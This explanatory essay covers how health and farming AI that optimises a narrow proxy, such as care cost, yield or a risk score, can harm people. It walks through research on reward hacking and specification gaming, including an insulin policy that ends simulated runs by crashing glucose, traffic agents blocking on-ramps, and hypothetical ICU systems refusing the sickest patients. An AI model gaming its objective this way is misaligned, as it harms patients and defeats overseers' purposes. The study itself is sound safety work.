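# Health and farming AI that optimises a narrow goal and causes wider harm

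## What a narrow goal is and how it can cause harm

Developers of AI for medicine, public health and farming usually build a system to raise or lower one measurable quantity, such as the cost of care, deaths in a hospital unit or the yield of a field. Patients, farmers and their neighbours also care about many other things, which nothing in such a design protects. Often this causes no harm, but sometimes the system meets its target and leaves people or land worse off.

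Many American health systems use a commercial algorithm to pick out patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. It ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked its scores against the medical records of almost 50,000 patients. At the score that triggers automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, because the country spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

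Drones that cut pesticide use do well on the usual measure, the chemical load on a field. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for "planet-centered" AI, argues that they still cause harm. Few smallholders can get the technology, so it speeds the consolidation of land into monocultures, which depend on heavy pesticide use.

The hospital harm was observed, whereas the claim of drone harm rests on an argument about a long causal chain. That argument is hard to check because, as the paper points out, no environmental metric was designed to detect the harm.

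### The terms

An *objective* is the quantity a system has to make as large or as small as possible. The *true goal* is everything the people affected want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. In the hospital case, the true goal was to help the patients with the greatest medical need, and predicted cost was the proxy.

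Many experimental systems for dosing patients or managing crops use *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained one on a simulated maize field. Each day the program reads the state of the weather, the plants and the soil, and chooses how much nitrogen fertiliser and water to apply. The rule that maps what it observes to what it does is its *policy*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, which on harvest day is

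$$r_t = w_1 Y - w_2 N_t - w_3 W_t - w_4 L_t$$

Here $Y$ is the yield, $N_t$ is the fertiliser applied that day, $W_t$ is the irrigation water, and $L_t$ is the day's nitrate leaching. Leaching happens when water washes fertiliser nitrogen below the roots, from where it can pollute streams and wells. On all other days the yield term drops out, leaving only the penalties for fertiliser, water and leaching. The designers choose the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ by hand.

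Training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward up to a final day, called the *horizon*, which here is the end of the season. Consequences after the horizon do not count. Later rewards also count for less. Tao and colleagues multiply a reward by a *discount factor* of 0.99 for each day of delay, so a dollar of harvest 100 days away counts for about 37 cents today.

Whether a trained policy does harm depends on what it is compared with. In their Florida experiment, Tao and colleagues used the schedule in a growers' guide as the comparison: 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare in four doses, with irrigation at fixed intervals. An existing practice like this is a *base policy*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy but doing worse than the base policy on the true goal. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes much the same thing as "specification gaming", in which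 a system achieves the measurable objective but defeats the purpose of the task.

Tao and colleagues report that their trained policies made over 45% more simulated profit than the base policies, with less environmental impact. This is presumably partly because fertiliser costs money, so even a pure profit objective discourages some of the waste that ends up in rivers.

### Three ways a proxy can be wrong

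In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort bad proxies into three kinds: those with the wrong weights (misweighting), those that use the wrong quantity (ontological misspecification), and those with too small a scope (scope misspecification).

A proxy can include the right things but give them the wrong weights. For example, one of the proxies Pan and colleagues built for a simulated pandemic penalises illness too little relative to the economy. For the maize field, Tao and colleagues trained policies under five sets of weights, four of which give nitrate leaching a weight of zero. The fifth gives it a weight of 5, against 0.2 for a kilogram of yield, so each kilogram of leached nitrogen cancels 25 kg of maize. Two of the other sets make irrigation water or fertiliser free. Tao and colleagues meant these sets to test how well the method adapts, and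 nobody proposed to farm by them, but many real growers do pay little for water.

A proxy can measure a different quantity from the one people care about. The standard medical example is using healthcare cost in place of medical need. The error is easy to miss, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy. In farming, the crop agents in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) have as their objective yield at maturity minus a weighted penalty for the resources they use. If anyone reads that penalty as protection for the environment, it measures the wrong thing, because the amount of fertiliser that leaches out of a field depends on the rain and on how much the plants take up, as well as on how much was applied. Designers have a reason to use the amount applied, since farmers know it, whereas Tao and colleagues list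 nitrate leaching among the things a farmer cannot readily measure.

Too small a scope means measuring the right thing over too little space or time. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is told to minimise deaths in an intensive care unit and learns to transfer the sickest patients or refuse to admit them. The unit records fewer deaths, but the patients die elsewhere. On a farm, the pesticide drones' objective covers too little space because it leaves out effects beyond the edge of the field. Yield at the end of a single season covers too little time because it leaves out the condition of the soil after the crop.

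The three categories overlap. Giving a term zero weight is arithmetically the same as leaving it out, and Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic proxy that omits political cost as a wrong quantity, though it could equally be called an extreme case of wrong weights. The categories are still useful because they call for different repairs. A designer can correct a weight in an afternoon once people agree on what it should be. Replacing cost with medical need requires different data, and widening the scope requires measurements from outside the ward or the farm, which the operator may have no right or incentive to collect.

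Not every wrong proxy does harm. Pan and colleagues tried nine, and five lowered the true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four that used the wrong quantity, and the only one with too small a scope. Nine cases, four of them from traffic and two from a video game, are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger. But they suggest that roughly correct weights may often be good enough, as long as the sum includes everything that matters.

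### Telling a bad objective from a mistake

Medical and farm AI also causes harm for reasons unrelated to its objective. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) reports an example from health experts in which an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, overestimated the oxygen levels of patients with darker skin. Doctors undertreated these patients as a result. The device was meant to give accurate readings, which is what everyone wanted, but it failed to do so.

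*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between harm caused by a wrong objective and harm caused by poor data or too crude a model when the objective is right. Maximising a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", while better data or a better model would help in the second case. A simple way to tell the two apart is to imagine a more capable system pursuing the same objective and ask whether the people affected would do better or worse.

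A better oximeter would read dark skin correctly, and the harm would go away. The same is true of the diagnostic models that Ueda and colleagues mention, which become less accurate when a new hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the training data. But the cost algorithm would cause harm even if it predicted spending perfectly, because it would correctly predict that the country will spend less on a sick Black patient than on an equally sick White one.

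A fault and a narrow goal can cause the same damage. Suppose two maize farms both apply too much nitrogen. On one, a faulty probe gives a nitrogen reading that is too low. The grower pays for fertiliser the crop cannot use, which reduces profit, and replacing the probe solves the problem. On the other farm, fertiliser is cheap, and the extra grain from a heavy dose is worth slightly more than the fertiliser costs. A better system would find the most profitable dose more exactly, but nitrate would still leach from the soil.

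Amodei and colleagues also describe a case in between, where the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot check for it often. For example, a doctor might be able to judge any single answer from an AI health adviser but have time to check only one in a thousand. Making the system more capable could help or hurt, depending on what it learns to do with the 999 answers the doctor doesn't check.

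A bad objective can look fine for a while. A crude predictor of cost still finds many sick people, and improving it may well help patients up to a point. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal, but in one of their runs both scores rose early in training and diverged only later. Comparing today's system with a slightly better one can therefore be falsely reassuring, because the test is about what happens when someone optimises the objective hard.

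The other caution is that more capable systems may fail erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs whenever it attempts the same task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Researchers ran several language models from 2025 at least 30 times per question on most of their tests, which covered science, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error was variance. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. A capable system that harms a patient in a difficult case may therefore be failing at random, with no fault in its objective.

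Running the system several times helps show whether harm comes from its objective, because such harm should appear in most runs. But errors of knowledge can also be consistent. An oximeter that reads high on dark skin, for example, does so every time. So after repeated runs have ruled out noise, one still needs to ask whether a consistent error comes from limited capability or from the goal.

### Who raised the concern, and on what evidence

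The best-known warning about farm AI is a forecast, a 2022 risk analysis by Asaf Tzachor and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that lists "narrow optimization" among the risks. In its scenario, a system told only to deliver the best short-term yield overuses fertiliser and, over the long term, erodes the soil. Excess nitrogen pollutes nearby waterways, and pesticides poison the local ecosystem. The evidence behind the scenario comes from older technology, since decades of breeding, chemistry and machinery aimed at yield brought new pest problems, pollution and a loss of biodiversity. Tzachor and colleagues want applied ecologists on design teams and early trials on supervised test farms, which they call "digital sandboxes".

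In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a set of interviews on AI and the environment, one expert also fears that AI will lock in unsustainable farming and prolong a two-century loss of agricultural biodiversity.

How likely the scenario is depends partly on whether designers still write such narrow objectives, and in late 2026 some still do and others don't. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, from September, makes yield at maturity its primary aim and saving resources a secondary one. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), a crop advice system from October, starts from profit and subtracts penalties for nitrogen leaching, water draining below the roots and loss of soil carbon over the season. It takes those values from a crop simulator, which is much easier than measuring them in the field, so designers who want a wider objective can write one.

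Medical authors have mostly worried about much more powerful machines. *Misaligned AI constitutes a growing public health threat* (BMJ, 2023) made the general claim in its title, and concrete cases came later. In *Artificial general intelligence* (2025), an essay for the general practitioners' site BJGP Life, the GP Armitage imagines an AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most fields. It might forcibly sterilise women if told to improve maternal health, because preventing pregnancy would prevent maternal deaths, or quarantine everybody if told to control infectious disease. Armitage repeated both cases that September in a journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025). Ueda and colleagues, mostly Japanese radiologists, add the case of a machine that must reach 100% diagnostic accuracy and subjects every patient to endless scans and invasive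 procedures.

All of these examples are hypothetical, and some require more assumptions than others. Forced sterilisation would require a machine with the power to coerce people. Ueda and colleagues also present the intensive care example as a danger of superintelligence, but a scoring tool that advises on admissions could produce that outcome if doctors followed its advice.

Armitage and Ueda et al. both cite the American algorithm that predicts cost as their example of a badly chosen objective that has already harmed patients. This is only one documented case for a claim about medicine in general, but health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

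## Why pursuing part of what matters can destroy the rest

One documented algorithm and a handful of thought experiments cannot show how general the danger is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used mathematics to study when an objective that leaves something out is certain to cause harm eventually, whichever things its designer includes.

### The model

The model has a person and a machine that can change the world. The person cares about $L$ things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes. For a farming district, these might be grain, groundwater, clean rivers and the health of farm workers. The numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ describe how much of each there is. The person's true goal is a function $U(s)$ that rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

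The attributes compete for limited resources. A cost function $C(s)$ rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value $b_i$, such as an empty aquifer.

The machine's objective is a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of them. The machine changes the world gradually, moving only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as the limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about how the machine works, so their results hold for any method of optimisation.

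Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose the machine stops while groundwater, which is not in the proxy, is still above its floor. Using up a little more groundwater would free resources that the machine could use to produce a little more grain. That state is possible and scores higher, so the process had not reached its final state.

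One of the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the same point informally years earlier. Russell said that a system will "often" set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

Reducing something that matters to its minimum can be harmless. If a unit of grain were always worth two units of groundwater, the best plan would be to turn all the water into grain, and a grain-only objective would do no harm. Such an objective becomes harmful when the last remaining units of something are worth much more than the first units used up.

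### Grain and groundwater

Suppose a district has 100 units to divide between grain $g$ and water left in the ground $w$, so that $g + w \le 100$. The true value is

$$U = \ln g + \ln w$$

With a logarithm, an extra unit is worth less the more there already is: one more unit of grain adds about $1/g$, and one more unit of water about $1/w$. The district begins with 20 units of grain and 80 of water. A unit of grain is then worth four times as much as a unit of water, so it makes sense to use some of the water. A system that maximises grain alone takes the district through these states:

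| Grain | Groundwater | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The district is best off with an even split between grain and water. Beyond that point, each extra unit of grain takes away more value than it adds, but the harvest has to quadruple before the district is worse off than when it began. After that, the value falls faster and faster, with no lower limit as the water approaches zero.

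In a trial that raised the harvest from 20 to 40, the true value would rise from 7.38 to 7.78, so even evaluators who could measure it perfectly would approve the system. They would be right about the range they tested, but they would learn little about a harvest of 90.

A district that started with 60 units of grain and 40 of water would lose value from the first extra unit of grain. So a trial is most likely to look good where whatever the AI's goal leaves out is still plentiful. Developers who want an early warning should test where it is already scarce.

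### When the loss is certain, and when it has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. For every level of true value $u$, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either breaks the cost limit or is worth less than $u$. If this holds and the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or below. Since $u$ can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

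Diminishing value is the usual way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value of a little more of it divided by the cost of a little more:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$$

The set is compact if three conditions hold: this ratio never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, value and cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and an extra unit never costs less than some fixed amount. In the grain district the ratios are $1/g$ and $1/w$ and every unit costs 1, so all three hold.

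The words "low enough" are important. Suppose that hard rock or an enforced law keeps 30 units of groundwater out of reach. The grain-only system then stops at 70 units of grain and 30 of water, which is worth 7.65, and the district ends up better off than it started. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) makes the general objection that the theorem shows optimisation would be ruinous if floors were low, but in a given case they may not be.

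Neth also thinks the compactness condition excludes too much. It fails if there is any limit to how bad things can get, but a bad proxy can clearly do damage even then. In the grain district, the unlimited loss comes from the logarithm. People who ran out of groundwater might move away or pipe water in, which would be a terrible loss but a finite one.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, maximising the proxy to the end must leave people worse off than they are now. In the grain district, this is true for any floor below 20.

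To check the condition, a hospital or farm can ask whether its system's objective leaves out anything whose complete loss no gain could make up for. Drinking water in a dry district is surely one such thing, but it is fine to leave out the look of a hospital car park because other gains could make up for losing it.

All these results describe the end of the process and don't show how quickly it gets there. They also assume that the machine can push every omitted attribute to its floor. One NeurIPS reviewer disagreed with the whole set-up because of this assumption, arguing that engineers design AI for specific, limited tasks and test the objective before they rely on it. This is a fair point about many medical and farm tools. An insulin pump cannot drain an aquifer, so its objective doesn't need to include groundwater. But the pump can affect other things that its objective may omit, and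 testing has the same weakness as the grain trial.

### Why a good track record can mislead

Designers do not pick proxies at random. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it goes along with the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind, which is usually current practice. They turn this into a definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy reward, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, with later rewards discounted. The proxy is a *correlated proxy* if

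$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

The average is over the situations $s$ and actions $a$ that occur under the base policy, weighted by frequency, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation over the same cases. So $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the proxy and the true reward under current practice.

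For a policy $\pi$ trained on such a proxy, reward hacking then means that

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Both definitions depend on the base policy. The same triage tool could count as reward hacking in a hospital with excellent doctors and as an improvement in a clinic with none. The definitions also exclude measures unrelated to the true goal, which aren't proxies, and policies whose mediocre results still beat current practice, though people might loosely call both cases reward hacking.

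A high correlation between a proxy and true value gives little protection. Suppose the grain district has harvested 15, 20 or 25 units, equally often, and left the rest as groundwater. The correlation between grain and true value is then 0.99, and an analyst would call grain an excellent proxy. If the harvests were 75, 80 and 85 units, the correlation would be −0.99. Another century of records from years with harvests of 15 to 25 units would not reveal this, because they would include no large harvests.

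The general reason is that situations that hardly ever occur under current practice contribute almost nothing to $r$, so the proxy and the true reward can differ there by any amount. Optimisation then selects whatever scores highest on the proxy, including things nobody has done before. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the proxy was average speed, which is associated with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward, based on everyone's commuting time, was about 25 times worse than under normal driving.

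A toy farming example has the same problem. A robot has to water tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to it to be watered. Training on the proxy cut its true score from 5.86 under the base policy to 2.35. Something similar could happen in the hypothetical intensive care unit that turns away its sickest patients. Deaths in the unit may be a reasonable guide to the quality of care while doctors admit patients by need, but they stop being one when the system scored on deaths also influences admissions.

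Laidlaw and colleagues tested five simulated environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone made the true reward lower than the base policy's. A positive correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that training on a proxy will improve the true reward. These results can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail, because several of the environments came from earlier research on reward hacking. Staying close to the base policy helps, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for policies that do.

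### What changes if there is waste to remove

The main objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that it leaves too little room for gains from reducing waste. Because the cost function rises with every attribute, a district that is using its whole budget can only get more grain by giving up something else. Real farms and hospitals rarely use their resources that efficiently. Canals leak, doctors order the same test twice, and crops don't absorb all the fertiliser that growers buy. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could miss this.

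Simple waste is the easier half of the objection to answer, because the model allows unused resources at the start. Suppose leaking canals lose 20 of the district's 100 units, leaving 20 units of grain and 60 of groundwater, worth 7.09. A grain-only system could repair the canals and double the harvest without touching the groundwater, raising the value to 7.78. This is a large gain, and everyone would be better off if the system stopped there. But under a grain-only objective, a unit saved from a leak is worth the same as a unit pumped from the aquifer, so the system would continue to the same end state as before.

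Whether pursuing a narrow objective leaves things worse overall depends on how much was being wasted at the start and how low the neglected attributes can fall. In Neth's example, two attributes start at 2 each, well within the budget. Maximising one drives the other to zero, but the total still rises from 4 to about 4.25. If both start at 3, the same process lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. An inefficient hospital or farm therefore has more to gain from a narrow objective, and less to lose, than one that already runs well.

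The model rules out gains that serve both the objective and an attribute it omits. It assumes that running down the omitted attribute always frees resources for the objective, but in practice this can make the objective harder to reach. If the objective counts next year's harvest, a grower who needs the same well next year loses grain by emptying it this year. A farm policy trained only on profit can also cut pollution, because using less fertiliser saves money. In such cases the first theorem does not apply, and pursuing the narrow goal protects the omitted attribute.

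This protection extends only to the most profitable dose, at which some nitrate still leaches. So where the two goals overlap, we should expect less harm than the theorem predicts, but usually more than people would choose if they counted everything that matters.

The overlap may also be temporary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under very powerful AI, applies the theorem to an AI that maximises one kind of consumption and ignores another that people need to survive, such as fresh water. If producing the first kind unavoidably produces the second, people are safe until someone invents a way to produce the first without the second. Farming has gone through a mild version of this. Growers once had to maintain soil fertility with manure and crop rotation to get a good harvest, but synthetic fertiliser let them get good yields with less of either. An objective that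 is harmless with today's technology may need to be reassessed when the technology changes.

### Objectives that include everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every attribute into the objective is not enough, although it removes the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that some proxy of this kind has its maximum at the state people like least among those where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

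In the grain district, a small error in the proxy is enough to cause this. Suppose the proxy is $g + 0.9w$, which gives water nearly the same weight as grain. Moving one unit from water to grain always raises the proxy by 0.1, so the system moves all the water, just as it would if the proxy left water out. The weight is only slightly off, but it is constant, so the last unit of water adds no more to the proxy than the eightieth. The reward for the simulated maize field is also a weighted sum, with a fixed penalty per kilogram of leached nitrogen. In a real field, however, each extra kilogram of fertiliser adds less grain than the one before, which usually stops a system well short of the extreme.

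If the proxy has the right shape, its weights matter much less. With the proxy $a \ln g + (1-a) \ln w$, the system stops at $g = 100a$. A designer who puts 60% of the weight on grain instead of 50% gets a value of 7.78, against a best possible 7.82. Any weight between 20% and 80% leaves the district at least as well off as it was at the start. This fits the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which wrong weights usually did no harm. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that terrible proxies exist. How likely training is to produce one is an open question.

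Another error is to reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a world with three states: a long wait with no reward, a step with a reward of -1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the wait begins again. For example, suppose a patient with a chronic illness waits 98 days, has an unpleasant test, receives a treatment worth 100, and goes back to waiting. The patient's net benefit is about 0.99 a day. Now suppose the designer gives the system a reward of 5 for each test, because tests lead to treatment. The system earns 1.05 a day if it follows the full cycle, but 5 a day if it tests the patient every day and never treats them. The patient then loses 1 a day, the worst possible result in this world.

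Marklund and colleagues argue that systems that learn their objective from people's choices are prone to this error. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy, and the choice looks the same either way. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the problem to arise wherever the real goal comes up rarely and the intermediate step can be repeated at will.

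The broadest of the recent results, by the same three researchers, is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It applies to any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing such an objective ends in catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the system's capability.

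The theorem's conditions are demanding. In the basic version, a system cannot use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other, so knowing that a nearly empty aquifer is harmful would not tell it that an empty one is bad. An extension lets it generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The theorem is also about systems that can find the best policy in a very complex world, and a tool that schedules irrigation is far less capable than that.

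A companion theorem in the same paper is more relevant to such tools. An objective can carry arbitrarily little information about the true goal and still improve on the starting point, if optimisation stops at the right point. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. In the grain district, it would mean stopping somewhere near 50 units of grain. The theorem does not provide a way to find the stopping point. Harvest figures would not reveal it, because grain is still rising when the true value starts to fall, so someone would have to measure the groundwater.

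## Simulated insulin dosing and pandemic control

In a simulator, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can train a policy on a proxy and see exactly what happens to the true reward. Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone can measure the true goal well enough to see when a narrow objective starts to do harm. Several teams have run such experiments in the same two health simulators. In one, a program doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, and in the other it sets a town's restrictions during an epidemic.

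### An insulin pump that decides every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over years, while too much can quickly lower glucose enough to cause coma or death.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested an insulin-dosing program on a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The simulator has 30 virtual patients, made up of ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose, which can be zero. It isn't given mealtimes, so it has to infer them from noisy sensor readings.

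The reward was a standard health risk score, counted as a penalty at every step. The score weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. A reading of 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, receives the same penalty as a reading of 280, even though the threshold for high glucose is 180.

Training on this one number gave a median risk of 6.50, lower than the 8.86 for the type of controller most common in commercial automated pumps, which Fox and colleagues had also tuned to minimise risk. Patients spent less time with low glucose (0.73% against 1.98%) but slightly more with high glucose (26.2% against 24.7%), as one would expect from a score that penalises lows more heavily.

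Even this reward had a dangerous flaw. Since every step brought a penalty, the program could reduce its total penalty by driving the patient's glucose below 10 or above 1,000, which ended the run early and, in effect, killed the patient. Fox and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run that way. In a test on six patients, the share of ten-day runs with a catastrophic fall in glucose dropped from 4.2% to 0.2%. The risk score was a reasonable measure of health at any one moment, but adding it up over time created the flaw.

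### A town with ten hospital beds

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, a team of AI researchers and epidemiologists, presented the epidemic simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020). It models 1,000 people who move hour by hour between homes, offices, schools, shops and a hospital with ten beds, and who infect each other when they meet. The program controls the government's restrictions. Once a day it receives test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections, and can then raise or lower the restrictions by one level or leave them unchanged.

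There are five levels of restrictions. Level 0 has no rules. At level 1, sick people are asked to stay at home and the size of gatherings is limited. Level 2 adds masks, closes schools and hair salons, and cuts contacts by 30%. Level 3 bans gatherings and cuts contacts by 50%. Level 4 also closes offices and most shops, and cuts contacts by 70%.

The original reward for each day, apart from a small penalty for changing level, was

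$$r = -0.4\,\max\left(\frac{n-10}{10},\,0\right) - 0.1\left(\frac{\text{level}}{4}\right)^{1.5}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in critical condition. One patient more than the hospital can hold costs 0.04, slightly more than a day at level 2. A day at level 4 costs 0.1. Infections and deaths have no term of their own, so ten critically ill people cost the program no more than none. Kompella and colleagues describe their scale for the cost of restrictions as arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to put in actual economic costs.

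The trained policy did better than the best hand-written rule on every measure compared. That rule went straight to level 4 after ten infections, stayed there for 30 days and then relaxed one level every ten days.

### What happened as the models grew

Earlier research on reward hacking consisted mostly of examples. Pan and colleagues were the first to systematically study how it changes as AI becomes more capable, using these two simulators among others. For each of their nine proxies, they trained neural networks of different sizes and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

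Four of the five proxies that lowered the true reward led to a sudden change in behaviour once the networks were large enough, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation, for example, only networks above a certain size learned to block the motorway's on-ramp.

The insulin proxy caused harm without a sudden shift, but one of the two pandemic proxies produced one. This proxy counted infections and restrictions, while the true reward also counted political cost. Larger networks brought in restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restriction low, so they did well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues still count this as a failure because people would be living under strict rules while hospitals were nearly empty, which might cause unrest.

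When the simulated government tested more people at random, the program had better information, but its policy scored about the same on the proxy and slightly worse on the true reward. This may be because more tests reveal an outbreak sooner, so the policy can act even further ahead of any sign the public can see.

Sudden shifts make it harder to catch harm by testing weaker systems first. In the grain district, the true value declined smoothly after its peak, so an observer could have seen the trend. In the pandemic simulator, someone who tested only small networks would have had little reason to expect what the larger ones did. The correlation between proxy and true reward also gave little warning, since for most of the proxies it was positive and stayed high after training.

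These results are a limited guide to current AI because the networks were tiny by today's standards and, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a larger network is not always more capable. The researchers did find similar patterns when they varied training time and the precision of the program's actions. The experiments show that a small increase in scale can change behaviour abruptly, but they can't establish the size at which a modern system would change.

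### How far the true reward fell

Laidlaw and colleagues later measured the damage against a base policy. The insulin base policy was a network that imitated a standard controller, and the pandemic one imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that real governments had used. The insulin proxy prioritised saving money, while the true reward measured the patient's health. The pandemic proxy again left out political cost. The table gives the true reward when nothing kept the trained policy close to the base policy. Scores nearer zero are better, and those for trained policies are medians of five runs.

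| Policy | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the insulin simulator, training on the proxy made the true reward about eight times worse than it was under the base policy. Training on the true reward would have gained 29,200 points, while training on the proxy lost 526,400, 18 times as much. Even a designer who was 90% sure of having the right reward would therefore do better, on average, by keeping the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, the loss was less than twice the possible gain (17.3 against 9.6), and results varied much more between runs.

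The insulin loss is so large presumably because the cheapest treatment is to give very little insulin. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), who reused both simulators in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the cost proxy as covering hospital visits as well as insulin. Whether this protects the patient depends on which visits are counted. Pan and colleagues priced hospital care using the cost of an emergency visit for low glucose, which results from too much insulin. If the proxy counts only those visits, a program can save on both insulin and hospital care by underdosing, because the harm from high glucose adds nothing to the measured cost.

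Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings mainly so that the program would optimise the proxy properly and reward hacking would occur. This was reasonable because they wanted to test ways of preventing reward hacking, but it means the table describes a failure they set out to produce.

### Is the true goal health or money?

Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator the other way round. In their text, the proxy is health risk and the true goal is the expected cost of treatment. Their argument is that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment plan to the safest one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose more than smaller ones did, but they also used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment was the more expensive one, so Pan and colleagues count it as a case where the true reward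 fell. (Their summary table is less clear. It lists the objective as minimising health risk, but describes the proxy as using risk in place of cost.)

At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The virtual patients need 16 to 60 units a day, so that amount would last one patient roughly 70 to 260 days. The larger networks' extra insulin must have prevented less than one visit per 4,200 units.

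One team reports a policy that protects health but costs too much, and the other reports a policy that saves money but harms health. Both call the result reward hacking. The results don't contradict each other, because each is correct given its own true reward. But the researchers chose which reward to call "true" before the experiment began, and the simulator can't show whether they chose well.

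Health is a much better goal than cost. Cost matters to patients, and some Americans with diabetes use less insulin than they need because they can't afford it, but this is mostly a reason to care about cost for the sake of health. Few patients would want the cheapest plan if it left them as ill as the plan in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also treat health as the true goal.

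Still, neither version captures the full goal, since patients want to be healthy and also to pay their rent. If each team had put both health and cost into the reward, they would have been arguing about the weights, which is easier to do openly. The right weights would also depend on who pays, so the same dosing policy can be harmful in one country and helpful in another. If a public health service supplied insulin free of charge, the safer treatment that Pan and colleagues count as a failure would also save the patient money, because it leads to fewer emergency visits.

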